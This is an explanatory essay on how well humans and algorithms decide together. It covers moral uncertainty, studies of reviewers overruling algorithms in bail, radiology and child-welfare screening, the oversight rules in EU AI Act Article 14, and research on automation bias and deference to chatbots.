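The director's calculation assumes that 10 and 1 are on the same scale. But the 10 is how bad refusal is if B is right, and the 1 is how bad payment is if A is right. Someone who believes in A may care mainly about treating all applicants alike, while someone who believes in B may care about relieving hardship. There is no fact from which the director could work out how many units of unfairness equal one unit of hardship.

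The answer can depend on the exchange rate. If each unit of loss under B is worth *k* units under A, the expected loss from following A is 4*k*, while the loss from following B stays at 0.6. Rule A is therefore better when *k* is below 0.15. Some moral views treat an act as either forbidden or permitted, with no degrees. Cox acknowledges these difficulties and does not claim a general solution. The example with the safe ruling avoids them because it doesn't require comparing losses.

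Philosophers have also defended following whichever moral theory one finds most likely, which is close to what Cox criticises. Johan Gustafsson, who once defended this approach, has since raised problems for it.

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson reject a more basic assumption, that what people ought to do depends on how confident they are in different moral views. A person who is sincerely convinced that cruelty is acceptable still ought not to be cruel. If they are right, the director ought to follow whichever rule is correct, and her 60% confidence has no bearing on that. But she doesn't know which rule is correct, and she still has to give the programmers an instruction. She seems to need some way of deciding under uncertainty, even if using it doesn't make the rule she picks correct.

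### How much to settle in advance

Cox thinks the debate should focus less on whether humans or machines decide better and more on how much to decide at once, which she calls the scope of choice. For example, a family can plan a week's meals on Sunday or choose each evening. Designers of a conventional machine decide many cases at once when they give it rules or an objective, while a judge can leave the next case open.

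Deciding in advance suits driving because drivers have no time to deliberate. Cox recommends a rule against swerving for squirrels, since a driver who swerves may end up in a ditch. The rule might work badly for kangaroos, but a machine that handles squirrels well and kangaroos badly could still be the better choice where kangaroos are rare. Courts have a stronger reason to decide narrowly, since part of their job is to face hard cases. A new case can also show that a rule was doubtful all along. If an applicant was late because she was caring for a dying child, the director might become less confident in rule A altogether, but a machine with A built in would keep refusing people.

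This objection to machines is weaker than it first appears, because designers can build the uncertainty into them. A program could easily do the director's calculation. Cox herself describes work by computer scientists on machines programmed to treat people's wishes as uncertain, and so to act cautiously or request guidance. A language model could also compare several moral views in each case and refer the case to a person when the views conflict. Someone would still have to decide which views to include and how much weight to give each, and a mistake there could affect every case the system handled.

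### Whether the objections are anthropocentric

*AI on the path to good decisions* (2026) expresses more confidence in machines. It argues that most objections to AI making decisions about people rest on anthropocentric assumptions, such as that only humans can make moral judgments or understand context, and not on evidence about the quality of decisions. The article describes modern AI systems as trained on selected human decisions and as an expression of collective human intelligence and ethics. It says they may already decide as well as an average person in some fields.

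Cox's argument about explanations partly supports this, because critics who demanded aligned explanations from machines assumed that good judges provide them. But her argument about "better" applies to humans and machines alike, so it is not anthropocentric. Evidence about the quality of decisions cannot answer it either, because researchers need a standard of quality before they can measure anything, and the director is unsure of that standard.

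Training on human decisions doesn't remove this problem. If most officials have refused late applicants, a model trained on their decisions will probably refuse late applicants too. It would do so because refusal was common in the training data, even though the common rule may be wrong. Cox allows that a model trained to predict humans might pick up some of the ways they deal with uncertainty, but doubts that it would do so in a principled way.

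Her reply is weaker where people already agree on what counts as a mistake, as with lead pipes and car crashes, and the article's call for evidence about results is right in those cases. Her reply matters more for sentencing and many welfare decisions, where people who claim that machines do better may be choosing between contested rules without saying so.

*AI on the path to good decisions* also argues that human and AI contributions have become too intertwined to separate, so one set of accountability standards should cover both. Cox agrees that people shape a machine's decisions at every stage. But it may still be possible to find out who chose the rule, even if nobody can tell whether the official or the model wrote a given sentence in a refusal letter. The sick applicant can ask the director to defend rule A, and the director can't answer by saying how accurately the machine applied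 it.

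## What happens when a person can overrule the machine

Institutions rarely let a machine make a serious decision alone. A welfare agency's software may recommend refusing a claim, but an official reads the file and can overrule the recommendation. People who care most about accuracy hope this human in the loop will catch the machine's mistakes, and people who think the agency owes claimants a human decision seem to get one. Whether accuracy improves depends on which recommendations the official overrules.

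### When overruling helps

In a yes-or-no decision, overruling the machine corrects the decision if the output was wrong and introduces an error if it was right. Suppose a machine is right in *C* cases and a reviewer overrules *k* of its outputs, of which *w* were wrong. The reviewer gains *w* right decisions and loses *k* − *w*, so the number of right decisions becomes *C* + 2*w* − *k*. This is greater than *C* only if more than half of the overruled outputs were wrong, the same condition that applies to exceptions to Meehl's formulas.

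Suppose the machine is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewer overrules 150 of its outputs, 40 of which were wrong. She corrects 40 mistakes but makes 110 new ones, so the number of right decisions falls to 830.

This reviewer has some ability to spot mistakes. She caught 40 of the machine's 100 errors, and 27% of the outputs she overruled were wrong, compared with 10% of all outputs. But there were nine right outputs for every wrong one, so she had many more chances to do harm than good. Having caught 40 errors, she could overrule at most 40 of the 900 right outputs without lowering accuracy. A better machine makes her job harder. If it were right in 990 of the 1,000 cases, even a reviewer who caught all ten errors would lower accuracy if she overruled more than ten right outputs.

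The condition treats all errors as equally bad. An employer might think, as in the earlier example, that dismissing an innocent worker is nine times as bad as keeping a guilty one. If the machine had recommended dismissal in all 150 overruled cases, the reviewer would have kept 40 innocent workers and 110 guilty ones. The review would have prevented 360 units of harm and caused 110, so it would have been worthwhile even though accuracy fell. With these weights, overruling dismissals prevents at least as much harm as it causes if at least one in ten of them is wrong. California's No Robo Bosses Act can help workers this way because its reviewer can stop a dismissal that the machine recommends.

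When there are more than two possible answers, as in medical diagnosis, the condition is stricter because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

### How human and machine teams perform

The best general evidence is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

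Vaccaro and colleagues compared different kinds of scores using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on which one was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments show the pattern:

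| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's classifications to reject. If they are right, human reviewers add the most on tasks that people already do better than the machine, where an institution has the least reason to use one.

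Combinations of person and machine lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options, but seemed to gain when people created something, such as a text or an image. The gain was uncertain because it came from only 34 results. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. Comparing a combination with the stronger of the person or the machine alone is also a demanding test, because an institution would have to know in advance which was stronger to use it.

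Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and found nearly the same pattern in 420 mostly newer papers. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.

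AI agents searched for studies, screened them and extracted the data for the update. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so the new figures deserve less confidence than the old ones. Still, the two analyses used almost entirely different studies and led to the same conclusion.

### Judges who overrule bail recommendations

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied real bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. This is the bail research that Sunstein cited. Judges received an algorithm's risk score for each defendant and its recommendation to release or detain. They overruled the algorithm for 12% of low-risk defendants whom it would have released and 54% of high-risk defendants whom it would have detained, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial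 Decisions* (2024), a summary by NBER, the research body that circulated the paper.

A judge may overrule the algorithm because she thinks its estimate of a defendant's risk is wrong. Or she may accept the estimate but think the city should tolerate more risk and jail fewer people, which is a value judgment and not a mistake. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

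The defendants the judges released missed court or were arrested again 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) more often than those the algorithm would have released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by overruling it at random.

As in the New York bail study, nobody could observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this using the near-random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. Without those estimates, the records would be consistent with anywhere from none to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The result held up under several estimation methods and definitions of misconduct. The comparison also matched the judges' legal duty, since the law told them to consider only the risk of misconduct.

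The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage probably came from information the algorithm didn't use. When surveyed, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race and were more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

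The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, but the better judges did not. A court could in principle let only its better judges overrule the algorithm, but it would first need enough of each judge's past cases to identify them.

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons other than accuracy. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions, perhaps because a judge who follows one can point to it if the defendant later commits a crime.

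Public pressure can also affect whether people overrule a machine. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. Watching reviewers more closely may therefore change how often they overrule a machine without improving their choices.

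### When the reviewer has a bias

A human reviewer can also undo a change that was meant to make the machine fairer. Suppose men and women both average 60 on a test, but a reviewer wrongly believes that men score ten points higher. If the software hides gender and predicts 60 for everyone, she may take this as an average of 65 for men and 55 for women. If it gives separate predictions of 60 for men and 60 for women, she has evidence against her belief.

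In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) proved that hiding group membership from an algorithm can widen the gap between groups when a biased person makes the final decision. They also ran an experiment in which people estimated test-takers' maths scores with the help of the average score of similar test-takers. When the average combined men and women, participants rated women lower than men, although the women had done better. When participants saw separate averages for men and women, the gap in ratings disappeared. The results were preliminary and covered only one task, but they mean that an audit of the software alone may not show how fair the final decisions are.

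### Radiologists with AI predictions

Doctors often know things about a patient that a machine does not, so they might seem better placed to combine their judgment with its predictions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists. They read chest X-rays from past patients, sometimes with an algorithm's predictions, sometimes with the patient's clinical history, and sometimes with both or neither. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

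The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the algorithm's but were no more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the algorithm did not have, helped slightly.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The algorithm's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability of a condition was near zero, but less accurate when it was intermediate. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure themselves, while those already confident that a condition was absent became less accurate.

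Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the algorithm's predictions too little weight compared with their own information. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, even though they and the algorithm had looked at the same X-ray.

Suppose a disease is present in half of all patients, and a radiologist sees a shadow that makes her 70% sure a patient has it. The algorithm also puts the probability at 70%. If its evidence were independent of hers, she should multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, which gives a probability of about 84%. But if the algorithm is responding to the same shadow, she should stay at 70%, because multiplying the odds would count the shadow twice and make her too confident.

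Agarwal and colleagues found that the decision for most patients was best left to either the radiologist or the algorithm alone. Better training might change this, because assistance would be worthwhile for many more patients if radiologists combined the information correctly. But the possible gain was modest. Even an ideal combination would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, while the algorithm alone was more accurate than 78% of them.

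A prediction can match the specialists' view and still be wrong about the patient. The algorithm also dates from 2019, and a newer system might make fewer uncertain predictions. But it would still rely on the same X-ray as the radiologist, so the risk of double counting would remain.

### The screeners who noticed

The strongest case for human review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, using records of the family's contact with welfare services, the courts and other agencies. For the highest-risk reports, a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

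The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong inputs. Some database searches had wrongly returned zero, so the screeners had seen scores that were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

The screeners had corrected for many of the errors without knowing about the fault. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been justified. Social workers decided the family needed services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

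The screeners were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool flagged as high-risk and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. This was better than accepting every flag, but most families flagged by mistake were still investigated.

The screeners heard the caller describe what had happened, while the tool had only administrative records. They could also open those records and see a family history that the tool had counted as zero. This information could help them catch something like Meehl's broken leg. The screeners had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

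In this study, a score counted as an error only if it differed from what the same model would have produced with correct inputs. The findings therefore show that people can catch faulty data, but not that they can predict harm to children better than a model that works properly. The Allegheny screeners and the bail judges may both be typical of people in their situations.

An institution that wants similar results should give its reviewers a second source of information. California's new employment law doesn't require this, so a manager may see only the timecards and never learn that a worker flagged for absence was on protected leave.

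### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Reviewers' willingness to overrule a machine also depends on how they feel about machines. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term algorithm aversion for choosing a human over an algorithm that is known to do better. In some of their experiments, participants used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a human's predictions or a statistical model's. Participants who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

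In later experiments by the same researchers, people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly. This suggests that an agency could let officials move a risk score by a few points, which might make them more willing to use it while limiting the damage from bad adjustments. But a narrow limit would stop them from correcting a score that was badly wrong, as some were in Allegheny.

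Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite preference in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants estimated things such as a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their answer. They moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The effect was weaker when participants chose between the algorithm and their own judgment. Experts in national security gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did, which made their answers less accurate.

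The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg's usually knew nothing about its record. A 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the decision doesn't need to be tailored to an individual. Otherwise, they tend to prefer a human. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found aversion in tasks that involve forecasting people's behaviour. Research on automation bias, which means following a machine instead of checking for oneself, has mostly concerned diagnostic tasks such as finding a fault in a cockpit.

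So people do not have a general preference for humans, and such a preference would not justify the always-human rule anyway. Dietvorst's participants preferred a forecaster who would earn them less money, and a patient who prefers a less accurate doctor may similarly end up in more pain than she expects. If a common preference were enough, Logg's results would justify replacing human advisers with algorithms, at least until people saw the algorithms make mistakes.

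People's preferences can still matter. A patient can usually choose who treats her, and a court that people distrust may struggle to get their cooperation. Many people may also dislike machine decisions for a good reason, such as having no chance to be heard. But that reason then has to justify a rule that prefers humans, and it may apply to a life sentence but not to a weight estimate.

### Losing the skill to disagree

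A reviewer can overrule a machine well only if she can do the task herself, and using the machine may weaken that ability. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues examined colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards.

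The drop may not be entirely due to lost skill. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random to use AI, and the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also lower than in the first period. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, this suggests something else changed, such as the workload or the patients. The study justifies a randomised trial but doesn't establish how much skill doctors lose.

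Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem is worse with AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task with little human direction. The person in charge may have to approve one action after another, often faster than she can understand them, and she eventually stops reading. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when the machine fails and she is needed most.

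Much of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence about agents comes from early studies and users' own accounts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Losing a skill also matters less if nobody will need it again, as with accountants and long division. But a reviewer's job is to notice when the machine is wrong, so an institution that relies on review needs its reviewers to keep this skill. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue and giving them regular practice at the underlying task, though the practice takes up some of the time that automation was meant to save.

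### Oversight that exists on paper

Legislators have mostly assumed that human review works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, others required that officials be able to overrule it, and the strictest required "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence for any of these approaches, because most research suggested that people could not reliably do what the policies required.

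Green argues that policies requiring officials to oversee algorithms can do more harm than good. They let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm because an official is supposed to catch its mistakes, and then blame the official when she doesn't. Green would make the agency justify the algorithm before using it. The agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any proposed human review works. It could go ahead only after the public had examined this justification and approved it through a democratic process.

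The evidence from bail and radiology supports Green's doubts about reviewers. But Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people with AI usually did better than people alone. An agency that relies on unaided officials might therefore improve its decisions by giving them an algorithm, even if they overrule it badly. Green's proposal would be more even-handed if the agency also had to report how often its officials make mistakes without the algorithm. Otherwise the public might reject a flawed algorithm and keep a worse method that nobody has measured.

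*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system look safer, much as they use greenwashing to make products look kinder to the environment. Readers can't tell from the phrase what the person sees, when she can step in or whether she ever changes a result. European law may encourage this vagueness, since Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

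Wilson and colleagues go too far when they infer from the 2024 meta-analysis that better AI may lead to worse outcomes. Where the AI was stronger than people, combinations of the two did worse than the AI alone but much better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.74. In the hotel-review task, for example, the AI raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69%. A better model may widen the gap between the team's performance and the AI's own without making the team's decisions worse.

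Language models may make review harder in another way. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review rests on assumptions that no longer hold for general-purpose AI. An officer who receives a risk score can compare it with the case file. If she receives a summary of the file instead, every sentence may be true and an important fact still missing, and she has to read the whole file to find out. Checking properly then takes about as long as doing the work without AI.

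### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's main rule on human review, Article 14 of the AI Act, avoids some of these problems. It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, welfare and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs, watch for faults, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

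Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as using facial recognition to pick someone out of a crowd. In most such cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The second check reduces mistakes only if one person catches what the other misses, and two people looking at the same blurred image may well miss the same mistake.

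The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them through the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, separately from the proposed change to the GDPR. According to The National Law Review, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

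Article 14 requires that people be able to overrule a system, but doesn't itself require anyone to measure whether they do it well. An organisation could check this by recording each output, the reviewer's decision and what happened afterwards, and counting how many of the overruled outputs had been wrong. That would be easy for timecards but hard for bail, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The organisation could also slip a few cases with known errors into a reviewer's ordinary work. This would reveal the errors she accepts as well as those she overrules, including any she accepts because the output seemed certain.

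## Why people believe wrong answers from machines

A reviewer who has seen a system give hundreds of right answers may stop expecting wrong ones. She then checks less and notices fewer mistakes, so the system begins to seem infallible. A fast, fluent answer can have a similar effect on a first-time user. Psychologists studied this problem in aircraft cockpits long before people could ask chatbots for advice.

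### Cockpits and a staged fire

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports one of the founding experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine instead of checking for oneself. According to Aviation Today (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator. Half had only the instruments, and half also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the volunteers who had it did worse than those who didn't.

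Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake people make when they rely on machines. In an omission error, a pilot misses a problem because the computer did not flag it. In a commission error, she follows a wrong recommendation even though her instruments contradict it.

A later study, *Automation*, compared how people handled the same events with and without an aid. People with the aid made omission errors when it failed, but did modestly better on all the other events. Whether an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails. For example, an aid that raised accuracy by 2 percentage points when it worked and lowered it by 40 when it failed would help overall if it failed less than about 5% of the time.

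Professionals make these mistakes too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that they sometimes remembered seeing evidence that had not been there. A pilot who follows a false alarm may sincerely report that the instruments confirmed it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions from an AI system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

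In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would trust a robot with their safety. A robot guided each participant through a building, and the researchers then set off smoke and fire alarms. All 26 participants followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly minutes before. In further tests, some people followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

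The participants may not have thought they were in danger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* also mentions that they may have been polite or assumed that the experiment required them to follow. Some people refused to follow the robot only when it made mistakes during the emergency itself, and others followed it even then. This contrasts with algorithm aversion, in which people abandon a machine after seeing it make a mistake. Participants may have thought that a robot could be bad at ordinary guiding and still lead people out of a fire.

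### How a record comes to look clean

Robinette's participants saw the robot's mistakes, but users of other systems often don't. A user can judge a system only by the errors she notices. If a system gets a share *e* of its answers wrong and she notices a share *d* of those errors, she sees an error rate of *e* × *d*.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 10 are wrong. A user who catches only one of the errors may conclude that the system is right 99.9% of the time, when it is right 99% of the time. That gives her a reason to check even less, which makes the system look even more accurate.

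Luck can start this process, because even a perfect checker has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finding no errors in the first 50 answers from this system. The user who catches a tenth of errors has a 95% chance of finding none.

In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein points out that users never discover some errors. An office worker who asks a chatbot whether a contract clause is enforceable may never find out that the answer was wrong, because nobody disputes the contract. By contrast, a driver learns that the navigation system was wrong when the road ends. Stein credits ChatGPT and other AI tools as co-authors and presents no new data, so the essay does not show how often errors go undiscovered. But the distinction is useful, because users can learn from experience whom to trust only if they find out about mistakes.

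### Reading confidence into a quick answer

People also judge a source by how sure it seems. This works fairly well in conversation, because people often hesitate when they are unsure. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) examined how people judge the confidence of machines.

In the first of seven experiments, 113 participants watched an agent choose which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident the agent seemed from 0 to 100. The researchers described the agent as another person in some rounds and as a robot in others, but generated its choices and response times in the same way. Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. They rated both as more confident when they answered faster, and speed affected the robot's ratings more.

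In another experiment, the researchers removed the pictures of the agents and changed only the label, so that participants watched either "a human" or "a computer algorithm". The algorithm still seemed more confident, by 57 to 48. It also seemed more confident in a quiz about which of two countries had more people, but the gap was smaller when the agents judged emotions. Participants were also more willing to take advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

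In the final experiment, Colombatto and Fleming led participants to expect one agent to be more accurate than another, and participants then read more confidence into that agent's choices. This helps to explain the gap, since people seem to already believe that machines are accurate and interpret their choices accordingly. The gap was largest at first and narrowed as participants watched more choices.

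These agents picked images or countries and did not write anything, so the results don't measure the effect of fluent prose. But users can misread both the speed and the fluency of a chatbot. Its speed depends partly on the length of the answer and how busy the company's servers are. It can also write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, because it was trained to produce plausible text.

Participants gave ratings about 11 points lower when the agent chose wrongly. They could look at the images themselves and often tell that the choice was wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot a question because she doesn't know the answer usually has no such evidence to check.

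### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI makes people less likely to decline to answer when they don't know. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

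The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost every question wrong. In the first experiment, one group of participants could send each question to the model, while the others had no AI. The group without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and the group with AI declined 6%.

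The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used answers the researchers had saved from the first. The difference became larger. The remaining experiments also measured how many answers were right. The table gives the results for participants who had no money at stake:

| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
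|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. People followed it even though they had not requested it.

Access to AI reduced correct answers to about a third of their previous level. If people had used the AI only for questions they would otherwise have declined, they would have added wrong answers without losing any right ones. So some people must have given up right answers or missed ones they could have worked out. This much deference is surprising, because earlier research found that people usually give too little weight to other people's advice.

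Participants also became more confident. In experiment 2, those without AI rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100, and 28% of their answers were right. Those with AI rated it at about 76, and only 10% were right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That goes too far, since participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to fool the model. Someone whose chatbot had answered most of her earlier questions correctly would have had some reason to trust its answer about a film. Several stronger models often answered these questions correctly, although all of them failed on the hardest one.

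The experiments show how much people can lose by trusting a machine outside the area where it does well, but not how often that happens. If the AI had usually been right, it might have been better for fewer people to say "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people say this as rarely when the AI is usually right.

### Following answers that people could check

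Few participants could check the colour of a film costume from memory, but *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles that anyone can check with some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

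Participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They used it on about half of the puzzles and followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time.

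Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own thinking. They distinguish this from using a calculator for one step of a problem. However, they observed participants' answers, not their thoughts, so they could not tell someone who never checked the explanation from someone who checked it and wrongly found it convincing.

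The chatbot also raised people's confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Even so, people with access to this very unreliable chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people without it. The chatbot was right about half the time, which was better than many participants could manage alone. But it harmed the people who would have solved the puzzle if it had not misled them.

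### When deferring is reasonable

People learn most of what they know from sources they can't check, such as doctors and encyclopedias. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites Hauswald's argument that an AI system can play the same role, because its users know less than it does on some subject, can't see how it reaches its answers and defer to it. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because a system may be better than the person.

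People can have good reason to follow a machine that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, a user is right 60% of the time, and she can't tell which of the system's answers are wrong. She will be right 95% of the time if she always follows the system, but only 88% of the time (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%) if she follows her own judgment in a random fifth of cases just to stay independent.

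But the 95% has to apply to the kind of question she is asking. A chatbot may be very accurate about the plot of a famous film but often wrong about the costumes, and its answers may sound equally confident on both. A good doctor will often say that a question is outside her field, while Marcoccia and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend not to express uncertainty. The record also has to come from answers that were checked. If someone has never checked a chatbot's answers, the fact that she knows of no mistakes isn't evidence that it makes none.

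The argument also assumes that she can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Shaw and Nave's participants could often have done so, since a few seconds of addition exposes the bat-and-ball mistake. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who thought about the reasoning. It also cites Kapania and colleagues, who found that users in India often treated AI judgments as correct and safe whatever was at stake. Someone who defers for good reasons should be more careful when a mistake would do more harm.

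### When less checking is a fair price

Stein claims that making a system more reliable can make matters worse, because people check less. If a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases and a reader catches a share *d* of the errors, uncaught errors make up *e* × (1 − *d*) of all cases. Stein's claim is true when this share rises as *e* falls.

Suppose a system is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases. Its user knows this, so she checks carefully and catches 80% of the errors, leaving two. The developers then improve the system until it is wrong in only 1 case in 100. The user relaxes and catches only 10% of the errors, leaving an average of 0.9 per 100 cases. She checks much less well than before, but the people who rely on her work still receive fewer than half as many errors.

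In this example, complacency can't cancel the improvement, because even if she stopped checking altogether, only one error would get through instead of two. But if the developers had only halved the error rate, from 10 to 5, and she relaxed as much as she did in the example, 4.5 errors would get through, more than twice as many as before. A moderate improvement is more dangerous than a large one if both make people equally careless.

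The count also doesn't measure how bad each error is. A careful reader may have caught the most serious errors first. If each error that got through the old system did 1 unit of harm, and each one that gets through the new system does 3, total harm rises from 2 units to 2.7. The reader also loses practice at spotting mistakes.

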